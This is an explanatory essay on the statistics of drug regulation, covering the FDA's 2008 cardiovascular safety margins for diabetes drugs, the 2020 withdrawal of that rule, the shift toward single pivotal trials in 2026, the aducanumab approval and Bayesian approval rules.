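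A required sample size hurts small firms most, because they may be unable to raise the money for a trial even when it is worth running. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) proposes that the regulator pay part of the cost of a trial that proceeds in steps. After each step, the regulator either approves the product or asks for more evidence, and the firm decides whether to continue. The firm doesn't have to commit the full cost at the start, and the public stops paying if the firm gives up.

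Rules that regulate only a test's result encourage designs that meet the standard without serving its purpose. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, enrol the patients most likely to respond or measure an outcome that is easy to improve. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows how applicants could fit trials to a standard systematically, using machine learning to plan adaptive trials around a regulator's fixed test, including which subgroups of patients to recruit. Such planning can make trials more efficient, but if the test rewards the wrong thing, it also helps applicants exploit that flaw.

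Strategic design doesn't always harm the regulator. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which people playing researchers could influence which sample they presented to an evaluator. The researchers always benefited, and the evaluators also did better when accepting a claim had a low or intermediate cost, but they did worse when the cost was moderately high. Strict rules on how applicants select patients may therefore be most useful for products whose approval carries substantial risks.

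## Tests that look for harm, where a weak test favours the applicant

A company that must show its drug works has reason to avoid a weak trial, which might miss a real benefit and prevent approval. The incentive reverses when approval depends on the trial finding no harm. A trial too small to detect a harm will usually find none, and it is also cheaper.

Suppose a new injection causes a severe allergic reaction in 5% of patients, and the regulator will approve it if nobody in the safety trial has one. A trial of 20 patients has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing the reaction, while a trial of 100 has a 0.6% chance. A company that suspects the problem will therefore choose the small trial, and so will a company that is sure its injection is safe, because extra patients add cost and can only lower the chance of approval. If half of all new injections have the problem and every company runs a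 20-patient trial, 26% of the approved injections will cause the reaction.

### What a clean result rules out

A trial in which nobody is harmed doesn't show that the rate of harm is zero. It shows that the rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the size of the trial. The usual choice is the 95% upper limit, the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. With n patients, it solves:

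(1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05

The answer is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Patients, none harmed | 95% upper limit on the rate of harm | Chance of missing a 5% harm | Chance of missing a 1% harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 299 | 1% | Under 0.0001% | 5% |

Ruling out a 1% rate therefore takes 299 clean, independent attempts. If a company gives 30 patients ten injections each, and the reaction depends on the patient's immune system, it has made 30 independent attempts rather than 300, and the upper limit on the reaction rate is about 10%.

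### Making the applicant rule out the harm

The remedy is to make the applicant show that any harm is smaller than a margin set by the regulator. The regulator approves the product only if the upper confidence limit on the rate of harm falls below that margin. With a margin of 1%, a trial that finds no harm in 20 patients fails, because the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

Under this rule, the maker of a safe product has its own reasons to run a large trial, so the regulator doesn't have to specify a sample size to get one. Suppose an injection harms one patient in 1,000. In a trial of 299 patients, a single reaction would put the upper limit above 1%, so the injection has only a 74% chance of passing. A trial of 473 patients can still pass with one reaction, which raises the chance to 92%, and a trial of 628 can still pass with two, which raises it to 97%. If approval is worth $100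 million and each patient costs $10,000, going from 299 to 473 patients costs $1.7 million and adds about $18 million to the expected return.

An injection that harms exactly 1% of patients has at most a 5% chance of passing, whichever of these trials its maker runs. The maker has to fix the size of the trial beforehand, because adding patients after each bad result would give the injection extra chances to pass.

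### The FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs

Many harms also happen to people who never take the product, so the trial has to compare people who take it with people who don't. People with type 2 diabetes, for example, already have a high risk of heart attack and stroke. The FDA approved diabetes drugs because they lowered blood sugar, which protects the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but it did not require proof that the drugs were safe for the heart.

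FDA (2018) lists several findings that had made that look unwise. In 1970, researchers reported that patients on tolbutamide died of cardiovascular disease about two and a half times as often as patients on diet alone. In trials of muraglitazar, 1.47% of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67% of the others. In 2007, a pooled analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone, a drug already on the market, raised the risk of heart attack by 43%. A year later, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control recorded 257 deaths in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group.

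The rosiglitazone analysis led to a congressional investigation, and in July 2008 an FDA advisory panel voted 14 to 2 to require heart-safety evidence for all new diabetes drugs, according to *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016). The FDA later cleared rosiglitazone, so the concern that did most to bring about the rule was probably mistaken.

The rule itself appeared that December in FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document. It uses the risk ratio, which is the rate of heart events on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group, and sets two margins:

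- Before applying for approval, the company should show that the upper limit of the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the ratio is below 1.8.
- If the upper limit is between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA can still approve the drug, but the company generally has to run a further trial to bring the limit below 1.3.

The guidance adds that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8.

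The guidance gives no number of patients or events, but the margins imply one. What matters is the number of heart events, because patients who have none say little about the ratio. If the drug has no effect on the heart, the two groups are equal in size and the company wants a 90% chance of passing, it needs:

events = 42 ÷ (natural logarithm of the margin)²

This gives 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and 611 for a margin of 1.3. Lisa Yanoff of the FDA presented the same numbers to an advisory panel in 2018, in slides published with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018). If 3% of patients have an event each year, the company needs about 4,100 patient-years of follow-up to meet the first margin and 20,400 to meet the second. The two steps let a drug reach the market after about a fifth of the follow-up needed to meet the second margin.

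Earlier applications contained far fewer events. FDA counted 18 in the original trials of alogliptin and 40 in those of saxagliptin. The next table shows how trials of different sizes would perform under two rules. The first approves a drug unless the trial shows a statistically significant increase in risk, and the second applies the 1.8 margin.

| Heart events in the trial | Drug that raises risk by 80% passes the "no significant increase" rule | Harmless drug passes the 1.8 margin |
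|---|---|---|
| 18 | 76% | 24% |
| 40 | 54% | 46% |
| 122 | 10% | 90% |

Under the first rule, a harmless drug passes 97.5% of the time whatever the trial's size, so its maker gains nothing from running a larger trial. The maker of the harmful drug gains from running a smaller one. Under the 1.8 margin, the harmful drug passes 2.5% of the time at any trial size, and the maker of the harmless drug has to collect enough events to show that it is harmless.

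The margin also makes risky drugs more expensive to test. For a 90% chance of meeting the 1.3 margin, a trial needs about 230 events if the drug cuts heart risk by 15%, 611 if it has no effect, and about 1,500 if it raises the risk by 10%.

### What the trials found

By 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance, and all eight met the 1.3 margin. The figures below come from slides by two FDA reviewers, Tania Condarco and Mahtab Niyyati, presented at the same meeting and published in the same set as Chong's.

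| Drug | Patients | Heart events | Risk ratio | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1,222 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Alogliptin | 5,380 | 621 | 0.96 | 1.16 |
| Lixisenatide | 6,068 | 805 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| Exenatide | 14,752 | 1,744 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 772 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Liraglutide | 9,340 | 1,302 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Canagliflozin | 10,142 | 1,011 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
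| Semaglutide | 3,297 | 254 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Seven of the trials recorded more than the 611 events needed for the 1.3 margin. The semaglutide trial was designed only for the 1.8 margin and recorded about twice the 122 events it needed. One reason to collect extra events is to improve the chance of showing a benefit. If a drug cuts heart risk by 13%, a trial with 611 events has about a 40% chance of showing a significant reduction, and one with 1,300 has about a 70% chance. The last four drugs in the table showed a significant reduction, and Evidence-Based Diabetes Management's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018) reports that companies went back to the FDA for permission to advertise such benefits.

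The rule also changed whom companies tested. In the original saxagliptin trials, 3–13% of patients had coronary disease, and other companies excluded people with serious heart problems. Once companies needed cardiovascular events, they recruited older and sicker patients, who have more of them. In the later saxagliptin trial, 78% had established cardiovascular disease.

These larger trials revealed harms that the earlier ones had missed. Patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure 27% more often than patients on placebo. More patients had amputations in the canagliflozin trials, and more had eye damage in the semaglutide trial. None of these was the harm that the FDA had asked companies to rule out, and some may be chance findings. The heart-failure result, for example, is hard to interpret because a large trial of sitagliptin, a similar drug, found no increase, as Regier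 and colleagues note.

### The cost and the change of course in 2020

Pink Sheet (2008), a trade publication, reported a forecast that a company might need 4,000 to 6,000 patients at about $30,000 each, or $120–180 million before long-term follow-up. Most of the trials turned out larger. *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure* describes one with more than 14,000 diabetic patients that cost nearly $250 million, 23% of it for monitoring. Jennifer Green, a diabetes specialist at Duke University, told the FDA's 2018 panel that a large trial could cost more than $500 million, according to Healio's *FDA committee debates merit of CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018). Robert Ratner of Georgetown University told the same panel that 26 heart trials had enrolled over 190,000 patients, and argued that the FDA should not make companies run trials to show a neutral effect.

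It is less clear how many drugs the cost kept off the market. Regier and colleagues report that at least one large company, Bristol-Myers Squibb, left the diabetes field and that others cut their investment because of high costs. But Evidence-Based Diabetes Management cites an American Diabetes Association paper that rejected the idea that the trials were discouraging development. The FDA approved thirteen new non-insulin diabetes drugs in the decade after the guidance, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

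The 2018 panel voted 10 to 9 to keep requiring proof of heart safety for every new diabetes drug, including those that had shown no sign of a problem in earlier trials. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record that most members wanted to replace the two steps, and many favoured a single margin before approval, such as 1.5. Testing against a margin of 1.5 would take 256 events.

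The FDA also had a legal difficulty. It can require a safety trial after approval only if it formally finds a safety issue that needs investigating. Pink Sheet (2018) pointed out that this put the agency in a dilemma after eight trials showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. Reassuring results from the trials a rule requires can therefore remove the legal grounds for keeping the rule.

In March 2020, the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance. Its replacement, the draft FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), has no general margin. Instead, it asks for a minimum amount of testing:

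- at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug in Phase 3 trials
- at least 1,500 patients who take it for a year, and 500 who take it for two
- at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over the age of 65 and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease, with some patients counting in more than one group.

The FDA may still ask a company to collect enough events to rule out a given risk if there is a specific concern about its drug.

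Eight clean trials out of eight are weaker support for this change than they seem. By the zero-event calculation, they are compatible with up to 31% of new diabetes drugs harming the heart. The true uncertainty may be greater, because the eight drugs belonged to only three classes and the rule may have discouraged companies from developing riskier drugs. Most of the 2018 panel also thought the FDA should judge each drug separately, since nobody knew why some of them protected the heart.

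The new approach relies on Phase 3 trials to reveal a problem. If 1% of patients in the comparison group have a heart event each year, and each group is followed for 4,000 patient-years, a drug that raised the risk by half would lead to about 60 events, compared with 40 in the comparison group. The trials would find a statistically significant increase only about half the time. Without a margin, the company gains nothing by collecting more events than the FDA asks for, unless it hopes to show a benefit. The 2020 draft saves a lot of money if nearly all new drugs are safe for the heart, but it would catch fewer of the unsafe ones.

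### Who picks the margin

Statistics can show how many events a trial needs to test a given margin, but not how much harm is acceptable. Most of the 2008 panel thought an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable. The FDA's second margin falls in that range, but its first, 1.8, is far more lenient. A drug that raised heart risk by 30% would meet it about 44% of the time in a trial with 122 events, and doctors could then prescribe the drug for years while the second trial ran. Two of the experts Regier and colleagues interviewed called the system a "problematic compromise" and would have preferred a full trial before approval.

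A tighter margin quickly becomes impractical. Lowering it from 1.3 to 1.1 would raise the number of events required from 611 to 4,627, which would take about 154,000 patient-years of follow-up. An applicant will argue for a wide margin and can point to these numbers. The regulator should choose the margin before it sees any results, based on how much benefit the drug offers and whether patients have safer alternatives.

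Expressing the margin as a ratio can hide how many people it affects. A 30% increase in heart events means nine more per 1,000 patients each year if the usual rate is 3%, but three more if it is 1%. The drug's benefits would have to be three times as large in the first group to make up for the harm.

A drug that raises the risk by almost 30% is unlikely to meet the margin. With 611 events, the estimated increase in risk has to be about 11% or less, and a drug that truly raises the risk by 20% passes only about one time in six.

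### When careless trials make two groups look alike

Errors in a trial tend to hide differences between the groups. That usually hurts a company trying to show a benefit, but it helps one trying to show that its drug is no worse than the alternative. Setting a margin for how much worse the drug may be doesn't solve this, because the confidence interval accounts for chance but not for careless work.

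Suppose a drug raises heart risk by half, and a trial records 150 real heart events on the drug and 100 in the comparison group. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the risk ratio is 1.93, so the drug fails the 1.8 margin. If careless doctors also record 100 false events in each group, such as chest pain that they mistake for a heart attack, the counts become 250 and 200, the ratio falls to 1.25 and the upper limit falls to 1.51. The false events pull the ratio towards 1 and make the result look more precise, so the drug passes. Missing some real events in both groups does less damage, because the trial has fewer events and a wider interval.

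Before 2008, companies relied on whatever heart problems the trial doctors reported. The 2008 guidance recommended that an independent committee check each event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. Members of the 2018 panel disagreed about whether this was necessary. Some thought it made the counts more accurate, while others worried it could introduce bias or change how the trial doctors behaved.

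Patients who stop taking the drug cause a similar problem. If a drug raises risk by 50% while patients take it, but they take it for only 60% of the trial, the measured increase is about 30%. The comparison group's treatment can also hide harm. In the eight diabetes trials, doctors could give patients on placebo other blood-sugar drugs, and if some of those had harmed the heart, the new drug would have looked safer than it was.

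A company can also reach the required number of events by following many patients for a short period. Following 20,000 patients for one year yields about as many events as following 5,000 for four, but the one-year trial can't reveal a harm that takes three years to develop. The 2008 guidance suggested at least two years of data for this reason, yet patients in the alogliptin trial were followed for only a year and a half on average. A regulator that relies on a margin still needs rules on how long the trial runs, how many patients stay on the drug and who checks the events.

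## How many trials the US substantial-evidence rule requires

For most of the past six decades, the FDA usually required two trials to approve a drug. It based this requirement on section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress amended in 1962 to require "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The section defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. The evidence must be good enough for such experts to conclude, fairly and responsibly, that the drug has the effect claimed on its label.

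### From two trials to one

The 1962 text doesn't mention two trials. *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998), an FDA guidance document, gives two reasons for the agency's view that Congress generally wanted at least two, "each convincing on its own". Congress wrote "investigations" in the plural, and a Senate report suggested that the phrase "adequate and well-controlled investigations" described the amount of evidence as well as its quality.

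The agency made exceptions, such as approving timolol for preventing deaths after a heart attack on the basis of one large multi-hospital trial, because the benefit was so clear that repeating the trial would have been unethical. In 1997, Congress wrote this flexibility into section 505(d) with a clause that lets the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence" if the agency decides, based on relevant science, that the two together are enough. The clause uses the word "may," so an applicant with one good trial can't insist on this.

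The law has stayed the same since then, but the FDA's advice on how to meet it has changed several times. The 1998 guidance accepted a single trial with support from related trials, such as trials of the same drug at another stage of the disease. Without such support, it generally accepted a single trial only for drugs that prevented death, irreversible illness or a serious disease, and only where a second trial would be practically or ethically impossible. A 2019 draft kept two trials as the general rule but described a large multicentre trial as another way to meet it. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness With One Adequate and Well-Controlled Clinical Investigation* (2023), also an FDA draft, listed seven kinds of confirmatory evidence, including animal studies and records from ordinary medical care. It advised that a more persuasive trial would need less confirmatory evidence.

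The biggest change came in February 2026, when Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would require one trial plus confirmatory evidence unless it had a reason to ask for more. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. Both have since left those posts.

In June, the FDA followed with a revised draft of the 2019 guidance. It drops the idea that one large trial can legally count as two, so every applicant with a single trial would need some confirmatory evidence. The agency plans to withdraw the 1998 guidance once the draft is final, but the draft wasn't final by early December 2026. The FDA's website lists it as "Not for implementation", and Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, published on 3 December, still described it as a draft, with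 the comment period closed since 22 September.

### What a second trial does about luck

A useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials, each at a significance level of 0.025. Requiring only one trial, with nothing else changed, would let through 40 times as many useless drugs.

But a regulator can get the same protection from a single trial by setting a stricter significance level. The table assumes that a trial of 1,000 patients has 90% power at a significance level of 0.025.

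| What the applicant must pass | Total patients | Useless drug passes | Effective drug passes | Share of false approvals, prior 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at 0.025 | 1,000 | 1 in 40 | 90% | 20% |
| Two trials, each at 0.025 | 2,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 81% | 0.7% |
| One trial at 1 in 1,600 | 2,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 91% | 0.6% |
| One trial at 1 in 1,600 | 1,600 | 1 in 1,600 | 81% | 0.7% |
| One trial at 1 in 1,600 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 51% | 1.1% |

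A single trial of 2,000 patients rejects half as many effective drugs as two trials of 1,000 each. A single trial with 20% fewer patients would perform as well as the two trials.

The single trial does better because the two-trial rule uses the data inefficiently. A drug that just passes both trials is approved, although an ineffective drug would produce pooled results that good by luck about once in 360 attempts. A drug with an overwhelming result in one trial and a near miss in the other fails, though its pooled results may be far more convincing. If luck were the only danger, the regulator should prefer one big trial with a strict significance level.

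### What only a second trial can catch

The FDA's 1998 guidance gave other reasons for wanting two trials. A single trial can have a bias that nobody notices, or its result may depend on local conditions, such as the patients' diet or how doctors there define the disease. Occasionally an investigator commits fraud. A stricter significance level can't fix these problems, and adding patients to the trial makes a wrong result look more certain.

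Suppose one trial in 20 has a hidden flaw that makes a useless drug pass. One large trial at the 1-in-1,600 level would then pass about one useless drug in 20, nearly all because of the flaw. Two trials at the 0.025 level, with unrelated flaws, would pass about one in 180. If 10% of tested drugs work, and the flaws don't affect how often those drugs pass, about a third of approvals would be false under the one-trial rule and 6% under the two-trial rule. So even a small risk of hidden flaws can reverse the single trial's advantage.

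The second trial loses this advantage if it repeats the first one's mistake. If patients in both trials can guess which treatment they are on, and both trials measure an outcome that patients' expectations can improve, an ineffective drug may pass both. The protection also weakens if the company uses the same poorly chosen comparison drug in both trials. The FDA's 2026 draft warns about this and suggests that two different trials may be more persuasive than two identical ones. The 1998 guidance gives the example of enalapril, a heart-failure drug. One trial showed that it improved patients' symptoms over several months, and another showed that it helped sicker patients live longer.

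Vesnarinone, another heart-failure drug, shows how wrong one impressive trial can be. In a seemingly well-designed trial at many hospitals, it cut deaths by 60%, with an extremely low p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if the drug did nothing). In a second trial, the same dose raised deaths by 26%. Patients in the second trial were sicker overall, but the FDA found that this didn't explain the difference, because results also conflicted among equally sick patients.

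The FDA refused to approve vesnarinone before the second trial's results were available. Higher doses had seemed to work less well than lower ones, patients' symptoms hadn't improved, and measurements of blood flow hadn't changed. The agency caught this mistake by checking whether the other evidence fitted the first trial's result. That supports the idea that other evidence can sometimes substitute for a second trial, provided that reviewers are as willing to count it against the drug as for it.

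### The two routes in the 2026 draft

The June 2026 draft offers two main ways to win approval with one trial.

The first route combines an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which the FDA generally expects to come from other controlled trials. For example, if a company's drug is already approved for cancers that have resisted other treatments, the trials behind that approval could support a single new trial in patients who haven't been treated before. Trials of other approved drugs in the same class can also count if those drugs work in a similar way and have had consistent effects. A company may need permission to use a competitor's data.

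The draft doesn't define "strong" numerically, but a second trial provides a benchmark. Passing a trial with 90% power multiplies the odds that a drug works by 36 (0.90 ÷ 0.025), so evidence that fully replaces the second trial should be about 36 times as likely to appear if the drug works as if it doesn't. If the evidence is only five times as likely, a drug with a 10% prior chance of working has a 5% chance of being useless after one passed trial plus this evidence, compared with 0.7% after two passed trials.

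The second route is for a company that has no strong confirmatory evidence when it plans its trial. The early research that justified starting the trial may then be enough, if the trial itself is "highly persuasive". The FDA expects such a trial to have most of these features:

- It enrols a broad range of patients at several sites, including enough Americans, and compares the drug with current standard care.
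- Its main outcome matters to patients, such as death or irreversible illness.
- It has enough power to demonstrate the effect convincingly, and a significance level that suits the drug's prior probability of working.
- The measured benefit is large enough to matter, the estimate is precise and the p-value is persuasive.
- Other outcomes chosen in advance point the same way, such as fewer strokes as well as fewer heart attacks.
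- Results are broadly similar across groups of patients, such as those at different stages of the disease.
- Nearly all patients complete the follow-up, and the conclusion survives reasonable changes in the assumptions behind the analysis.

Every company that reaches a pivotal trial has some early research, so on this route the confirmatory evidence adds little and the case for approval depends almost entirely on the trial. The early research also already helped determine how likely the drug was to work before the trial, so counting it again as confirmation would make the case look stronger than it is.

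Most of the features on the list make hidden flaws less likely or easier to spot. For example, a trial at 50 hospitals would reveal if one hospital produced the whole benefit. The features don't protect against a flaw that affects every site, such as a badly chosen outcome or a mistake in the central database. The draft also gives no p-value for a highly persuasive result. To guard against a chance result as well as two trials do, the threshold would have to be 1 in 1,600. A company that planned a trial of 1,000 patients to meet a threshold of 0.025 would have only about an even chance of meeting the stricter one.

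The draft still allows the FDA to recommend a second trial if the first left out patients who are likely to take the drug, was too small or short to assess safety, or had some other weakness. Even then, the company may propose a different single trial that fixes the problem.

For severe or rare diseases, and for those without a good treatment, the FDA may accept weaker confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory or clinical evidence that the drug corrects the enzyme defect that causes the disease, or a patient registry showing how soon people die without treatment. The February article, by contrast, listed the science of how a drug works as one form of confirmatory evidence without limiting it to such diseases.

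### How often one trial has been enough

Approval on one trial was common well before 2026. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* counted each approved use of a new drug separately and found that the share of approvals with at least two pivotal trials fell from 80.6% in 1995–97 to 60.3% in 2005–07 and 52.8% in 2015–17. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* found that of the 49 new drugs approved in 2020, 28 (57%) had one pivotal trial, 17 had two, and four had three or more.

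| Period | Approvals with fewer than two pivotal trials |
|---|---|
| 1995–97 | 19% |
| 2005–07 | 40% |
| 2015–17 | 47% |
| 2020 | 57% |

The 2020 figure counts drugs rather than approved uses, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others, but the direction is clear. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, also found that the number of studies behind each approval declined steadily between 2016 and 2024, and that the most common number from 2017 was one.

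These counts don't show how much of the change came from a softer standard. Part of it may be due to a shift towards cancer drugs and treatments for rare diseases, for which the FDA has long accepted less evidence. Prasad and Makary noted that single trials already supported most cancer approvals. The counts also treat all trials alike, although a single trial with 10,000 patients and a clear effect on survival can be better evidence than two small ones. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, made this point about the large heart trials he had worked on, which essentially met the statistical standard of two trials.

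The share of approvals that relied only on trials without a comparison group rose from 4% in 1995–97 to 17% in 2015–17. In such a trial, every patient takes the drug, and the FDA has to judge from other information what would have happened without it. This can work when the drug shrinks tumours that almost never shrink on their own. For most diseases, such a trial gives much weaker evidence than a randomised one, so losing the comparison group may matter more than losing the second trial.

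### Aducanumab and a split result

Two trials of the same drug can disagree, as they did for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Biogen ran two trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. After more data came in, one trial showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than patients on placebo, but the other showed no benefit.

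A split like this is weak evidence. If each trial had 90% power, an effective drug would pass exactly one of the two 18% of the time, and a useless drug would do so 4.9% of the time. The split therefore multiplies the odds that the drug works by less than four, compared with 36 for a success in the only trial run and nearly 1,300 for two successes. If a drug had a 10% chance of working before the trials, a split result raises that to about 29%. Most earlier Alzheimer's drugs had failed, so 10% may be too high for aducanumab. The early stopping also makes its results harder to judge than this calculation suggests.

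In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked. None of the eleven voted yes. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through "accelerated approval", which the advisers had not been asked to consider. This route lets a company show an effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly reduced the amyloid plaques that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA accepted this as the substitute. It required Biogen to run another trial to check whether patients benefited. Biogen ended that trial before it could settle the question, when it gave up the drug for commercial reasons in 2024.

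The FDA changed what the company had to prove after seeing the results. Formally, it didn't lower the standard of proof, because the law requires substantial evidence for accelerated approval too, and the drug's effect on plaques was well established. The agency could defend the change as flexibility for a terrible disease with few treatments. But announcing beforehand that plaque removal would be enough might have led to a better debate about whether plaques predict memory loss.

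When one trial can be enough for approval, it matters more how conflicting results are treated, because a company could run two trials and rely on the better one. The 2026 draft guards against this by counting all relevant trials. It warns that a trial that finds no effect, and is precise enough to rule out a meaningful one, could cast doubt on a successful trial unless there is a compelling explanation. The 1998 guidance was stricter. It presumed that one successful trial was unpersuasive if several similar trials had failed, unless there was a strong argument for setting the failures aside, such as that they were plainly too small.

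### The case for one trial

Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial greatly reduces the chance of an ineffective drug passing by luck, but they argue that this matters most when companies test substances that are effectively inert. Modern companies usually know what a drug is meant to do in the body and can measure whether it works that way. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts. Its effect was so large that the fall in deaths from the disease was visible in national statistics.

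Some drugs, such as imatinib, don't need a second trial, but it is harder to know how often a convincing mechanism fails to produce a benefit. The FDA's estimates imply that at least 70% of drugs that enter Phase 3 don't get through it, and most of those had promising biology. The 1998 guidance also described drugs that acted on the heart exactly as intended but made patients more likely to die. Some suppressed irregular heartbeats, and others made weak hearts pump more blood.

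Prasad and Makary's argument about trial quality is stronger. Two trials can both give the wrong answer if they use a poor comparison drug or a dubious outcome measure. They believe reviewers will scrutinise a single trial more closely. They also expect companies to save time and money, since they estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30–150 million, and they predict a surge in drug development.

Whether the savings justify the extra mistakes depends mostly on the prior probability that a drug works. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, each trial has 90% power at a significance level of 0.025, and a company runs a second trial only if the first succeeds. The table shows what happens if the regulator drops the second-trial requirement without replacing it.

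| Prior probability that a drug works | Extra effective drugs approved | Extra useless drugs approved | Second trials avoided | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | About 112 | $3.4–17 billion |
| 50% | 45 | 12 | About 460 | $14–69 billion |

At a prior of 50%, the change is attractive unless approving a useless drug does much more harm than approving an effective one does good. At 10%, most of the additional approvals are mistakes, and the case for the change depends on saving money and getting effective drugs to patients sooner. Confirmatory evidence should prevent some of the mistakes, but if approval costs less, companies have more reason to test drugs they doubt, which would lower the prior.

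### Objections from former officials, companies and Europe

Many of the objections concerned how the FDA made the change. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, who asked which data and which staff had informed a policy published as a two-page opinion article. Richard Pazdur, who led the agency's cancer centre for many years, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he left partly because of the policy and how it was made public. Califf found the factors in the article reasonable but wanted more detail, including on how the FDA would monitor drugs after approval. The June draft addresses some of these complaints about detail but includes little on monitoring.

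Others think the FDA was already making too many exceptions. NCHR, a non-profit health research group that takes no money from the companies whose products it studies, raised this concern about the 2019 draft. Under the old reading, a company had to explain why one trial was enough. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that under the new default the FDA may instead have to justify asking for a second. That would make it harder for a reviewer with vague but sensible doubts to insist on a second trial.

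Companies have their own reasons for caution. An industry expert who spoke to Al-Faruque anonymously said that firms wanted to know when they would need two trials but couldn't find out from the announcement. The draft leaves much of this open because it doesn't define a highly persuasive result and bases the final decision on a review of the whole application. A company could plan one trial, get a good but unspectacular result, and then learn that it needs another, which would take longer than running both at the same time from the start.

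Relying on a single trial also leaves a company more exposed to accidents. Clinical Supply Leader gives the example of a 4% chance that a supply or conduct failure, such as a drug shipment that gets too warm, ruins a trial's data. The chance of losing two independent trials this way is 0.16%, so a company running only one is 25 times as likely to end up with no usable data. This comparison slightly overstates the old rule's advantage, because a company that needed two successes still had to repeat a ruined trial. The investment analyst Andrew Tsai similarly thought the policy might be riskier for some developers, though it could help companies in fields such as psychiatry and cardiology, according to the trade news site BioPharma Dive.

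Psychiatry may benefit less than Tsai expects. Prasad and Makary reserve the right to ask for two trials when the outcome is short-term or tends to fluctuate, or when a drug's mechanism is vague, and many depression drugs fit that description.

The savings will also be smaller for companies that sell in Europe. The European Medicines Agency has accepted applications with one pivotal trial since 2001, but only if the trial is "exceptionally compelling" and its statistical evidence is "considerably stronger than p<0.05", Clinical Supply Leader reports. In September 2026, the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". A company whose single trial would satisfy the FDA but not the European agency may still run a second one. The FDA would then see that result too, though perhaps only after the drug was on sale.

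## Using prior information in the approval standard

The value of a second trial and how strict a single trial should be both depend on how likely the drug was to work before it was tested. If a trial has a significance level of 0.025 and 80% power, 3% of approvals will be for drugs that don't work when the prior probability is 50%, but 37% will be when the prior is 5%. The table shows the significance level that would keep this share at 3%, and the number of patients a trial would then need to keep 80% power.

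| Prior probability | False approvals at a level of 0.025 | Level that holds them at 3% | Patients needed, compared with a trial at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8% | 0.1 | 43% fewer |
| 50% | 3% | 0.025 | The same |
| 20% | 11% | 0.006 | 42% more |
| 10% | 22% | 0.003 | 66% more |
| 5% | 37% | 0.0013 | 89% more |

The FDA's June 2026 draft on substantial evidence allows a stricter level when the prior is low. Its reasons for a looser level include the severity of the disease and the difficulty of running a large enough trial, but not a high prior. An applicant with good earlier evidence therefore has to get credit for it as confirmatory evidence or through a Bayesian analysis.

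### The FDA's Bayesian draft

FDA's advice on such analyses is in its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The guidance was still a draft in June, when FDA cited it in the substantial-evidence draft.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which spreads probability over all the effects a drug might have, from harmful to very good. The trial's data turn this into a posterior distribution. The company wins if enough of the posterior probability lies on worthwhile effects:

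Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability the regulator demands. For a blood-pressure drug, the rule might require a probability above 97.5% that the drug lowers blood pressure at all. The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c:

- **From the error rate.** The company sets a at zero and chooses c so that a useless drug passes no more than 2.5% of the time. In a simple trial whose prior contains no outside information, c comes out at 0.975 and the rule is the same as the ordinary test.
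- **From the posterior probability itself.** If c is 0.98, a drug that only just passes has a 2% chance of being ineffective, and the regulator decides whether that is low enough. This works only if the prior is accurate.
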